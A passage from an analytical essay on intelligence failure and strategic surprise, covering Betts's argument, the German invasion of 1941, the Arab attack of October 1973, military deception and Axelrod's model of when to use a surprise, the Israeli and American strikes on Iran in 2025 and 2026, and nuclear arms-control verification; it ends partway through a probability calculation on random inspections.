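Betts's argument depends more on his claim that the proposed remedies create problems of their own. Officials using worst-case analysis assume that a rival who can attack will attack. They would have anticipated the attack on Pearl Harbor, but they would also have ordered so many alerts that commanders stopped paying attention. A devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the majority, soon becomes a formality. Some reformers want rival experts to argue in front of the leader on equal terms. Betts replies that this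 would strengthen the wrong arguments along with the right ones, and that a leader who is no expert would still have to choose between them. According to *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of his later book, he also warned that new centres for "fusing" intelligence from several agencies would reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

A rule telling officials to trust the analysts would have helped before the Cyprus crisis of 1974 but done harm before the October 1973 war. In 1974 American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis, whereas in 1973 officials disregarded the raw warning signs because finished analysis had played down the risk of war. After the 1973 war, reformers proposed that Israel strengthen its foreign ministry's research department, set up a central evaluation unit and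 appoint a chief intelligence adviser. Betts points out that the United States already had equivalents and had also failed to foresee the war.

"Inevitable" can mean two things here. In the weak sense, it means that some attack will eventually get through. Betts is surely right about that, but doctors and weather forecasters also eventually miss something. A service that recognises 95% of real preparations for attack, each independently of the others, still has a 64% chance of missing at least one of twenty. Raising the rate to 98% would cut that chance to 33%, which would be well worth having. In the stronger and more interesting sense, "inevitable" means that no reform will produce an improvement of that size.

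Critics object that the claim rests on a biased record. Successes are undercounted because a government that prevents an attack may keep quiet about how it did so, and the attack never enters the history books. The introduction to an interview with Betts on War Room, a US Army War College podcast, calls successes such as thwarted attacks far more numerous than failures. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's version of the objection, which is that if analysts predict war and the attacker cancels because it has lost surprise, the prediction turns out false and the analysts look foolish.

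A simple success rate would not show how well an analyst can warn of war, either. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and told worried people every year that there would be no war. He boasted that he had been wrong only twice, but those were the years when the two world wars began.

Betts replies that failure rates can still come down. The CIA's review describes his view as one of marginal rather than radical improvement, and FAS describes him as favouring incremental change. His position is reasonable, but nobody knows how many attacks good warning has prevented, so nobody can say how close the agencies already are to the limit. Dahl studied successes alongside failures, which is a better method than studying failures alone, even if most of the successes he could find were small. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*,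 explains why scholars keep trying. On Betts's account, accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, so it always seems that somebody could have used them.

### June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million men, 22 months after the two states signed their non-aggression pact. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Barton Whaley counted 84 separate warnings of the invasion, and Soviet files opened in the 1990s have added more.

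Hitler signed the directive to invade the Soviet Union on 18 December 1940, and by the end of the month the Soviet military attaché in Berlin had sent the first good warning, reporting that Hitler had ordered preparations for war. On 1 March 1941 the US State Department told the Soviet ambassador in Washington about the plan. In April Winston Churchill sent Stalin a message about German armoured divisions moving towards southern Poland. Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent in Tokyo with friends in the German embassy, reported in late May and early June that the embassy expected war in June. On 17 June Stalin received a report from an agent inside the German air force staff that preparations were complete and that the attack could come at any time. He wrote an obscenity on it and called the agent a disinformer. On the evening before the invasion a German soldier crossed the lines to say that the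 attack would start at dawn.

Stalin expected war with Germany eventually, but not before Germany had finished with Britain, because he thought Hitler would avoid fighting on two fronts. He also expected Hitler to make demands first, perhaps for grain or territory, which would allow a period of bargaining. And he suspected that Britain, which was fighting almost alone, was trying to drag him into the war. This suspicion had some basis, since Britain badly needed an ally, but it led him to give little weight to a warning from Churchill.

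Stalin took some precautions in the spring of 1941, when the Soviet army called up several hundred thousand reservists under the guise of exercises and began moving armies west. But he refused to put the frontier on full alert, for fear of provoking Hitler. An order to bring the border troops to readiness left Moscow only after midnight on 22 June, and it also told commanders not to respond to provocations. The German attack began about three hours later, before many units had received the order.

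Noise explains part of this. The warnings gave many different dates, several of which had already passed, and rumours of an ultimatum circulated along with rumours of an attack. But noise usually leaves people unsure, and Stalin was confident. Whaley made roughly this objection to Wohlstetter, arguing that the Germans had deceived Stalin with a clear but false account of what was happening.

The fixed belief fits much better. Stalin thought Germany was massing troops on the frontier to frighten him into concessions, but it would also have massed them there to attack. The build-up was about as likely on his theory as on the correct one, so the likelihood ratio was close to one, and each new division gave him almost no reason to prefer one to the other. It may even have strengthened his belief, since a bigger army would support bigger demands. The arrival or absence of demands would have helped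 to distinguish the two theories. None had arrived by the middle of June, when the German forces were almost ready, and he might have taken that as evidence against his view, but he kept waiting for them.

The case also fits Betts's point that leaders influence their analysts. On 20 March General Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a report that described the German plan of attack quite accurately. But he concluded that Germany would most probably move only after beating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was British or even German disinformation. Stalin had had several of Golikov's predecessors shot, so it is hard to know whether Golikov believed his own conclusion. The case is weaker evidence that failure was inevitable, because so much depended on Stalin. A different leader with the same reports might well have put the army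 on alert.

The Soviet Union met only one of Dahl's two conditions. By the last week Stalin had tactical warning about as precise as a government can hope for, but he was not receptive to it. He would probably have dismissed reports from a better agent in Berlin too.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, across the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. The 1970 ceasefire at the canal had formally expired, but both sides were still observing it.

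Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory that Israelis call "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes on its own cities, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. There was good evidence for the part about Egypt, because Egyptian leaders had said as much in private and had asked Moscow for the weapons. By late 1972, however, President Sadat had decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had.

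Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a large bombing campaign. Copple writes that Zeira thought the Egyptian air force could not be ready before the winter of 1973. But Egypt had concluded that it would lose too many aircraft in such a campaign, and it planned to send ground forces across the canal first.

Syrian forces were massing near the Golan in September, after Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in an air battle. Israeli analysts also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Since they didn't expect Egypt to attack, they concluded that the Syrians were nervous or planning a small reprisal. They therefore didn't count the Syrian build-up as evidence about Egypt, although two armies preparing at once should have made a joint attack seem more likely.

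Egypt gave a harmless explanation for its troop movements. From the late 1960s it had held yearly exercises near the canal that simulated an invasion of Israel, and Israeli analysts grew used to the surge of troops. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise. On 4 October it announced the release of 20,000 of them, which made the rest of the mobilisation look routine.

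Israel had also had a false alarm that spring. General David Elazar, the chief of staff, took reports of a coming attack seriously, while Zeira thought war unlikely. The army called up some reserves and strengthened its positions, at a cost of at least ten million dollars. No attack came, which seemed to vindicate Zeira and made Elazar look too easily alarmed. Betts, whose account comes from the Israeli scholar Michael Handel, writes that the command rated war more probable in May than it did in October. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers.

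The opposing signs grew stronger in the last days. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which a military exercise would not have required. Elazar put the regular army on high alert, but the reserves, who made up most of Israel's strength, stayed at home. Israel also had secret listening devices in Egypt. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira kept them switched off for most of the crisis to avoid exposing them, while his superiors believed they were working and were reassured by hearing nothing.

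The decisive warning came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser and an agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. At a meeting in London late on 5 October, he told the head of the Mossad that the attack would come around sunset the next day. Israeli leaders had the message before dawn. They spent part of the morning arguing about how many reservists to call up, and Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive strike. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, which gave Israel about ten hours of warning instead of the 48 its plans had assumed.

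The conception is again the best explanation. Israel had excellent sources and had noticed most of what Egypt and Syria were doing, so a shortage of signals does not explain the failure. The yearly exercises created some noise, but they misled analysts so badly because analysts already thought that Egypt could not fight. Unlike Stalin's belief, the conception depended on Egypt's lacking particular weapons, so analysts could in principle have tested it. They checked whether Egypt had received the weapons but not whether Sadat still thought he needed them.

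Betts's argument about remedies also fits this case. An army that responds to every serious warning will have more false alarms like the one in May 1973, and each one makes the next warning harder to believe. Copple adds that the Agranat Commission, the inquiry after the war, called for more room for dissent among analysts, and that the same faults returned fifty years later. Betts would expect this, but two failures half a century apart don't show what the reforms achieved in between.

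Dahl's account fits the last night before the war well. Once a trusted source gave a day and an approximate hour, leaders who had put off mobilising changed course within hours. Had Marwan spoken two days earlier, they would probably have called up the reserves in time. His earlier warnings complicate the account, because he had been one of the sources of the spring alarm. When a precise warning is wrong, or the enemy changes its mind, the leader is less receptive to the next one. More precision would hardly have mattered in Moscow, but in Israel a precise warning a day or two earlier might have changed the opening of the war.

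### Waiting for unambiguous warning

Copple opposes military plans that depend on a clear signal arriving in time, as Israel's did when it counted on 48 hours' warning. American planners commonly call such a signal "unambiguous warning". She describes a meeting at which US officers tried to define the term and, after more than 90 minutes, disagreed more than when they started.

Copple argues that officers treat unambiguous warning as a fact about the world, when it is a label for an analyst's high confidence. Another analyst, or the commander who reads the report, may see the same evidence differently. She borrows a chain of four steps from the strategist Thomas Mahnken to show how much has to go right. The intelligence service must notice the enemy's action, analysts must interpret it correctly, and leaders must decide to act and then choose the right action. If each step worked four times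 in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about two times in five.

Her example of a good outcome supports the same point. Three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence warned of an attack. Russian forces then moved towards the border in large numbers, and field hospitals appeared near it a few days before the invasion. For Washington, the warning was about as clear as it could be. France and Germany did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious, and the invasion surprised them.

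Copple wants military planners to work from ambiguous warning instead, and to base their plans on the rival's posture and its readiness to start a war. This is sound advice, particularly under an agreement, when the rival has lawful explanations for much of what it does. Her case would be stronger if she addressed the alert of May 1973, when Israel acted on ambiguous warning and suffered for it in October. She also writes that for every Ukraine there have been dozens of cases like Pearl Harbor, but she gives no count, and the objection about unseen successes applies to her as much as to Betts.

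### Degrees of failure

Betts and Dahl both write as if a warning either worked or failed, and Ikani thinks this leads governments to fix the wrong problem. If analysts saw the danger and warned the leader, who did nothing, a new analysis centre will not help.

She therefore judges a warning on three dimensions. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, the process dimension is whether the warning reached the people who could act on it, and the political dimension is whether those people took it seriously on its merits. Each has five grades: full success, near success, mixed result, significant failure and complete failure. The dimensions can conflict. For instance, an analyst who simplifies a report to win a minister's attention may make it less accurate.

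On this scale, 1941 and 1973 look less alike than they do in most lists of surprise attacks. Soviet agents supplied accurate reports, and although Golikov's summary drew the wrong conclusion, the reports reached Stalin in plenty of time. The political failure was complete. In Israel the analysis failed first, and Marwan's warning came too late for the full range of responses, which is close to Ikani's description of a significant failure. The political result was mixed. Meir's government acted on the warning the same morning, but its ministers had been reluctant to mobilise earlier, partly because it would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

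Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine as a full success within Washington, even though the invasion went ahead, because the Biden administration accepted it and had time to consider its options. The warning failed politically in Paris and Berlin, partly because officials there remembered that the United States had made false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and had been surprised by the fall of Kabul in 2021.

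Her grades are still judgements made afterwards, and people can disagree about them just as they disagree about what counts as failure. She offers her examples, a pandemic, Russian interference in an election and the annexation of Crimea, as illustrations rather than as a test. The scheme is especially hard to apply to a warning that may have prevented what it predicted. Historians disagree about whether Sadat meant to attack in May 1973 and then postponed it. If he did, and Israel's alert was one of the reasons, the warning that damaged Elazar's credibility was a full success.

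## Deception, and agreements or talks used as cover

Officials misread the evidence in 1941 and 1973 partly because the attackers deceived them. Germany presented its build-up as part of a plan to invade Britain, and Egypt presented its own as a yearly exercise. Neither could have hidden an army of that size, so each gave its target an innocent explanation for the visible build-up.

### Hiding and deceiving

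Deception goes further than hiding because it gives the target something false to believe. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, add that a lie becomes deception only if the target believes it. They also think historians declare success too early. A deceiver wants the target to believe something, act on it, and do so in a way that benefits the deceiver. If the target believed the story but would have done the same thing anyway, the deception gained nothing.

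Bruce (2020) writes in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* that a deceiver may supply information that is false, misleading or "even true but tailored". True information is especially useful to a state that can use an agreement or a negotiation as cover, because the exercise it announces may really take place and the meeting may really be scheduled.

Hiding alone seldom produces surprise. Barton Whaley studied 168 battles fought between 1914 and 1968, and the editor's introduction to Davis and Grabo, in *Deception*, summarises his results. Attackers achieved strategic surprise in 61 battles, but owed it to passive security in only four. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of the surprises. Whaley concluded that planning a deception made surprise eight times as likely. That figure probably overstates deception's effect, because commanders who plan a deception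 carefully are likely to plan the rest of the attack carefully too.

Some deceptions give the target more possibilities to consider. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used Plan Bodyguard to threaten invasions of Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Daniel and colleagues call this ambiguity-increasing deception, and think it helped to keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British pretended to prepare landings elsewhere and then twice pretended to postpone them, which left the Germans unsure of both the date and the place. According to a US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the intended effect is that the target delays its decision until it is too late.

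Misleading deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer convincing, as Germany did when it let Stalin go on expecting an ultimatum. In Operation Fortitude South, the Allies persuaded Germany that Normandy was only the prelude to a larger landing near Calais, and strong German forces waited there for six weeks after the real invasion. Most German generals still thought landings elsewhere on the Channel coast were possible, so Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude about three-quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete conviction. A misleading deception can also become ambiguous if the target delays making up its mind.

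A state planning a breakout often needs only to create doubt. Egypt's claim in 1970 that it was merely rotating missiles within the canal zone had only to make the violation arguable while construction went on, not to convince Washington. A state planning an attack usually wants its rival to feel confident, and an agreement helps because the rival already has a comfortable conclusion to hold on to. False confidence is harder to guard against than doubt, because a government that is confidently wrong sees no reason to keep forces ready for several possibilities, as it could if it knew it was confused.

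### How far analysts can cope

In April 1972 Euan Davis and Cynthia Grabo told a meeting of military planners that the average analyst was "almost totally unprepared" to deal with deception. They worked at the National Indications Center, the small American office that prepared warning reports. They thought supervisors and policymakers were little better prepared. Major crises were rare and happened in different parts of the world, so people who worked on one had seldom worked on another. The Pentagon's library had no catalogue entry under "warning" or "deception".

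Davis and Grabo proposed remedies that needed few resources. They wanted analysts to study past cases and senior officials to ask specific questions about possible deception, because a junior analyst who suspects a trick is usually in the minority and may never be heard. They also wanted planners to tell analysts what their own side was doing, so that analysts could recognise an enemy's reaction to it. They considered these steps more urgent than using computers or Bayes' theorem.

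They rejected the popular idea that Moscow lied all the time. A state that did so would lose the credibility it needed for an important lie, and Soviet denials about the missiles in Cuba carried weight in 1962 because Moscow rarely lied directly to an American president. The exercises announced around Czechoslovakia in 1968 were believed for a similar reason. For years the Soviet Union had announced major exercises in advance, and some exercise had always followed at the stated time and place, so many analysts reported the new "exercises" as fact. Some reviews written after the invasion still described them as real, with scenarios taken from the Soviet press.

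Grabo's book is more pessimistic than the talk. In a passage that Bruce quotes, Grabo warns that the most expert analyst may on occasion be "as vulnerable as the novice". One reason, according to Richards Heuer's psychology chapter in the volume by Daniel and colleagues, is that people told to expect deception still tend to favour their first hypothesis and to trust consistent evidence even when it is incomplete. The analysts of 1968 had plenty of experience with Soviet exercise notices, and it misled them. This suggests that training in past deceptions would help more than further years at the same desk.

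Suspecting everything doesn't solve the problem either. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed that Soviet deception was everywhere, and the agency spent about a decade doubting a defector, Yuri Nosenko, because of a supposed master plot. Bruce writes that this episode left many CIA officers hostile to any talk of strategic deception. But some of the deception was real, and the Soviet Union had disguised deep wartime command bunkers outside Moscow as research facilities. A US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of satellite images and following up the details that didn't fit.

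Checking a story for inconsistencies over time is promising because few deceivers can keep every detail of a false story consistent for ten years. This method suits bunkers and factories, which take years to build. It is less suited to detecting an coming attack, because there may be only weeks to check the story.

### Saving a deception for high stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when a state should use a means of deception that it can probably use only once, such as a double agent whom the enemy trusts or an established routine that the state can suddenly break. The victim learns of the trick once it has been fooled, so the state has to choose between using the deception now and saving it for an occasion that matters more.

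His dice example shows why waiting to use a surprise can be better, up to a point. The results he gives fit a game in which each roll of a die sets the stakes, from one to six dollars. A player who holds back the surprise loses that amount and rolls again, while a player who uses it wins twice the amount and ends the game.

A player who always uses the surprise on the first roll wins $7 on average, because the average roll is 3.5. If the player waits for a three or more, the average roll rises to 4.5 and the surprise wins $9. Waiting means an average of half a losing roll, at $1.50 per roll, so it costs 75 cents. That leaves $8.25, the best result available. A player who waits for a six wins $12 but first has an average of five losing rolls at $3 each, and so loses $3 on average.

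Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this into a more general model for computer attacks, which often depend on a flaw that the victim will repair once it notices. The model uses five quantities:

- *s* is what is at stake now.
- *V* is the average value of still having the means of surprise at the start of a period.
- *P* (persistence) is the chance that it survives to the next period if the owner does not use it.
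- *S* (stealth) is the chance that it survives if the owner does.
- *w* is a discount for having to wait, so with *w* at 0.9 a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.

Using the means now is worth *s* + *wSV*, the present gain plus whatever future value survives. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The owner should therefore act when *s* + *wSV* is at least *wPV*, which rearranges to:

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

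The right-hand side is the future value that the owner gives up by acting. If *w* is 0.9, *P* is 0.8, *S* is 0.4, and the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, then *V* is 5.77 under the best policy. The right-hand side is then about 2.1, so the owner should act when the stakes are 3 or more.

Axelrod and Iliev point out that in international affairs the biggest events matter far more than ordinary ones, so they change the six possible stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the other figures unchanged, *V* rises to about 20.3 and the right-hand side to about 7.3. The owner now acts only when the stakes are 8 or above. Waiting is also more worthwhile when the means is durable or when using it is sure to expose it. If it has only a one in ten chance of lasting until next year, the owner should use it at once, however little is at stake.

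The model helps explain what patience depends on, but there is little evidence that governments behave as it describes. Axelrod and Iliev find that it fits both Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and an Iranian cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. But they estimated the stakes after the attacks, and almost any attack looks rational if one assumes the attacker thought the stakes were high.

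Axelrod also assumes that using the surprise doesn't affect the stakes. That assumption fits a double agent waiting for a battle better than a government that can decide to start a war. In a note, he credits William Harris with the point that if the means of surprise might be discovered in any given year and important events are rare, its owner has a reason to use it in peacetime for something less important, such as influencing what the rival spends on defence.

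### What a record of compliance is worth

A rival that saves its deception for high stakes would keep its small promises, and so would an honest state. Keeping them is therefore weak evidence of how a state will act when the stakes are high, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. This conflicts with the ordinary view that states, like people, earn trust by keeping their word.

A rival's record of keeping small promises is evidence of honesty, but only up to a point. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival is honest, a 10% chance that it is an opportunist who cheats on half of all small promises, and a 10% chance that it is patient and will cheat only when the stakes are high. The observer would notice any cheating, and sees the rival keep ten small promises in a row. An opportunist would do that only about once in a thousand times, so the observer can nearly rule that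 possibility out, and the chance that the rival is some kind of cheat falls from 20% to about 11%. Seeing it keep more small promises would barely lower that chance further, because a patient deceiver would keep them too.

A clean record therefore rules out careless cheats but not careful ones, who are more dangerous. It can even make careful cheats more dangerous. In 1968, a false exercise notice was believable because years of earlier notices had been accurate, whether or not Moscow had planned it that way.

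Compliance is much stronger evidence of good faith when the state would have gained by cheating. A state that passes up a real chance to win the contest is less likely to be a deceiver waiting for a better moment, and a few such occasions should count for more than decades of filing reports on time. Egypt passed up no such chance when it held back along the Suez Canal before October 1973, because a small raid would have gained little and put Israel on guard. Compliance is also stronger evidence if the state's means of deception would not have lasted, because a deceiver would have had to act before losing them.

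The parties can try to ensure that no moment is worth saving a surprise for. Axelrod suggests carrying out a treaty in stages with roughly equal stakes, such as a step-by-step troop withdrawal. But equal stakes are not enough. The later paper finds that when stakes never vary, a state with a means of surprise should use it immediately, since no better occasion will come. A surprise at any stage must also gain the state less than it expects to gain from the remaining stages. This becomes harder to achieve towards the end, and in the last stage the state has nothing left to lose unless the parties value something beyond the treaty.

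### The strike on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran in the early hours of Friday 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. They had been discussing Iran's nuclear programme for two months, with Oman mediating. No treaty between Iran and Israel or the United States was in force, so Iran had only the expectation that nobody would attack before Sunday's meeting.

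*The perfect deception* (JNS, 2025), an article from the newspaper Israel Hayom, gives the Israeli version. Israel signed the operation order on Monday. The American envoy Steve Witkoff had announced he would fly to Oman for Sunday's talks, and Israeli intelligence sources spread reports that Israeli officials would meet him beforehand. Prime Minister Netanyahu's coalition seemed close to collapse over military conscription, and parliament voted on its dissolution on 12 June. Netanyahu was planning a holiday in the north, and his son's wedding was four days away.

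Iran could see some signs of danger. Washington had advised American personnel to leave parts of the region, and the foreign press was speculating about an Israeli attack. But Washington might have given the same advice if it only wanted to frighten Iran into concessions at Sunday's talks, so the evacuations were not clear evidence of a coming attack. President Trump's contradictory statements about Israel's intentions added to the ambiguity, whether or not he meant them to.

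The best evidence of what Iran expected comes from outside Israel, in a New York Times report published on the day of the strike that cited officials close to Iran's leadership. According to the report, Tehran had been preparing for an attack in case the talks failed but did not expect one before the Sunday meeting. It took reports of an imminent strike as pressure to make concessions. Some senior commanders had not moved to safe houses and were at home that night.

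On this account, the date of the talks was the most effective part of the deception. It gave Iran a plausible idea of when an attack would come, and Iran postponed its precautions accordingly. This meets the stricter test of deception because it changed what Iran did. There is much less reason to think the wedding mattered. JNS reports that news analysts took Netanyahu's personal plans as a sign that no attack was near, but offers no evidence that Iranian officials did. The coalition crisis was real, and may look like part of the plan only because the plan succeeded. Israeli officials also had an obvious interest in making the deception sound thorough.

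The article also leaves unclear whether the United States took part in the deception. It reports that Israel informed Washington in advance but had only "incomplete American endorsement". Witkoff may have intended to negotiate on Sunday, or he may have known that he would not, but the announced meeting misled Iran equally well either way. The answer matters more for later diplomacy, because a mediator can't easily reassure a government that believes the last invitation was a trap.

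### The strike of 28 February 2026

Eight months later Iran was in a similar position. The June war had ended in a ceasefire that Trump announced, without a signed treaty. The United States and Iran had resumed indirect talks and met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Oman said technical discussions would follow in Vienna the next week. On the morning of Saturday 28 February, the United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran.

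Israeli officials called the attack on Iran a tactical surprise rather than a strategic one, according to Ynetnews' *How Israel pulled off a second surprise against Iran*, which appeared about 12 hours after the attack began. People had publicly discussed a possible war for months, but in the officials' view Iran misjudged the hour. Israeli military intelligence and the Mossad believed that Iran expected a strike at night, so the attack came in the morning. They had spent months mapping the routines and regular meetings of Iran's leaders to hit as many as possible before the rest dispersed.

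Israel also tried to hide small signs of its preparations. Ministers who knew of the plan were told not to buy food for the emergency command centres before the weekend. Officials who were asked about the timing said truthfully that the strike would not happen on Friday, an example of tailored truth.

The claim that Iran was expecting a night attack is an Israeli assessment, which the attacking side made public just after it succeeded. The claim has some independent support, because Iranian state media confirmed that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the dead, and a government that expected an attack that morning would hardly have left him exposed. But his death shows only that Iran was unprepared at that hour, not whether its officials were relying on the talks, on any attack coming at night, or on their leaders' whereabouts being secret.

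Davis and Grabo use Whaley's list of what an attacker may conceal: its intention to attack at all, the time, the place, the strength of its forces or the style of the operation. Iran seems to have had reasonable warning of the intention in both June 2025 and February 2026. In 2025 it was wrong about the date because it assumed that the talks would take place before any attack. In 2026 the talks can't have been as reassuring, since talks had already been used as cover against Iran once, as Axelrod's argument would suggest. The attackers still achieved surprise by changing the time of day and the way they began the war.

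A government can correctly judge that an attack is likely and still lose heavily in the first hour. Precautions that depend on knowing the date fail if the government doesn't know it. Dispersing leaders for as long as the danger lasts might work, but this is hard to keep up for months while also governing and negotiating.

### Whether commercial satellites end surprise

Private companies now sell or publish satellite images that only a few governments could once obtain, but such images can show a military build-up without showing that an attack is imminent. Before the 2026 strike, MizarVision, a Chinese satellite company, had been publishing images of the American build-up in the Middle East, including F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base. Shortly before the attack, it reported that American fighters in the region were "all in position" and that it saw no sign of large-scale activity. It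 also suggested that if Israel struck first, it would probably do so alone.

The observation was useful, but the forecast was wrong. Ynetnews reports that about 200 aircraft struck roughly 500 targets in the opening hours, in an operation that Israel and the United States had planned together. The F-22s parked in Israel were some evidence for a joint attack, but an image of them could not show whether the United States had sent them for that purpose, to defend Israel, or to put pressure on Iran during the talks.

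The lack of activity was not reassuring either, because aircraft already in position, like the armies Grabo described, do not need to move until they attack, and the aircraft can reach their targets within hours. Satellite images of the Russian forces around Ukraine in 2021–22 had also left governments disagreeing about what Moscow would do.

Axelrod argued in 1979 that better means of observation might increase the potential for surprise and deception. For example, observers could come to depend on a source that has always been accurate, and a rival that knows when a satellite passes can arrange what the satellite photographs. There is no evidence that the United States or Israel did this to MizarVision. Its images seem to have been genuine, and the company drew the wrong conclusion from them.

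One company's mistake is weak evidence of how well a government with intercepted messages and human sources would have done. Commercial images make it much harder to hide a large force, and in 2026 they helped make the possibility of war public knowledge, but they were little help in predicting the hour or method of attack.

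## What verification adds, and why states limit it

Satellite images showed the American build-up near Iran in early 2026 but could not show what it was for. A party to an agreement can sometimes find out more, because the agreement may require its rival to report what it holds, announce its exercises in advance or admit inspectors. These measures give observers a baseline and let them check whether a harmless explanation is true. They also expose the inspected state to its rivals, so states have often refused them, even when they did not plan to cheat.

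### The tools, from least to most intrusive

National technical means are the least intrusive form of verification because a state can use them without anyone's permission. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have verified nuclear agreements since the 1960s. For some of their treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union used only satellites and, presumably, spies. Satellites worked well for missile silos, which are large and fixed, but badly for missiles on trucks, which can move at night.

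A declaration is a state's own report of what it holds and where. A state can lie in its declaration, but the lie makes its cheating easier to detect. Suppose a treaty allows 100 mobile missile launchers. Without a declaration, an observer who photographs a launcher in a forest learns almost nothing, because it may be one of the permitted 100. To prove a breach, the observer would have to find 101 launchers and show that none had been counted twice. If the state has declared its launchers by serial number and base, finding one that isn't on the list is enough. A cheating state then has to keep any extra launcher hidden all the time, including when its crew trains.

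A single sighting of an unlisted launcher proves that the list is wrong, but not why. An official may have made a mistake, or the launcher may have moved the day before, so the treaty has to set a deadline for reporting changes. Requiring a list still makes the observer's task much easier. In the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, even a facility under construction can count as undeclared, so inspectors don't have to show that it ever made anything forbidden. Washington had no such list at Suez in 1970, so it could not prove which missile sites were new.

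Notification requires a state to announce large exercises or troop movements before they begin. Unlike most verification, it covers activity that is lawful.

In routine inspections, inspectors visit declared sites to check that the declaration is accurate. At a nuclear plant, they measure the material, compare the result with the operator's accounts and confirm that the building matches its drawings. Continuous monitoring covers the time between visits, using cameras, seals or resident inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, the United States stationed inspectors for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check what came out.

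A challenge inspection goes furthest, because it lets one party demand a visit to a site that the other has not declared. No other kind of inspection deals directly with such sites, but somebody has to suspect the right place first. Baker notes that the IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives its members the right to request challenge inspections, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one has to accuse another in public, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

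### How much nuclear material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb. It also sets a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect that this much material has gone missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
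| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals differ because some materials are closer to a weapon than others. A state must chemically extract plutonium from spent fuel, which is highly radioactive, and must further enrich low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's cautious assumption that the state has already built its secret conversion plants, tested the process and finished the other parts of the bomb. Under that assumption, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time the state needs to convert the material.

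Monthly inspections leave a gap for plutonium metal, where timing matters most. The agency estimates that a state could turn the metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, so a state that took it just after one inspection could finish the components before the next. The amounts of material the agency assumes a bomb requires may also be too high. Its figure for plutonium is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg.

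Both goals apply to material that inspectors know about. After inspectors found undeclared nuclear activity in several states, the IAEA began looking in 1993 for ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If a state has one in force, the agency can draw what the IAEA glossary calls the "broader conclusion", that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can do so only if it has found no sign of diversion from declared stocks, secret production at declared sites, or undeclared activity anywhere in the country.

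According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency drew the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, for 75 states that year. For another 61 states with the protocol and 31 without it, the agency concluded this only about declared material. It could therefore vouch for all nuclear material in fewer than half of these states.

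### What random inspections can find

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they may choose some at random. Suppose a state has declared 100 sites, 5 of them are in breach, and inspectors visit 20. The chance of finding at least one breach is:

1 − C(95, 20) / C(100, 20)

C(95, 20) is the number of ways to pick 20 sites from the 95 that are clean, and C(100, 20) is the number of ways to pick 20 from all 100. The fraction is the chance that every visit is to a clean site.

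It is easier to work out by following the five bad sites. The first escapes inspection with a chance of 80 in 100. If it does, 79 uninspected places remain among the other 99 sites, so the second escapes with a chance of 79 in 99, and so on:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

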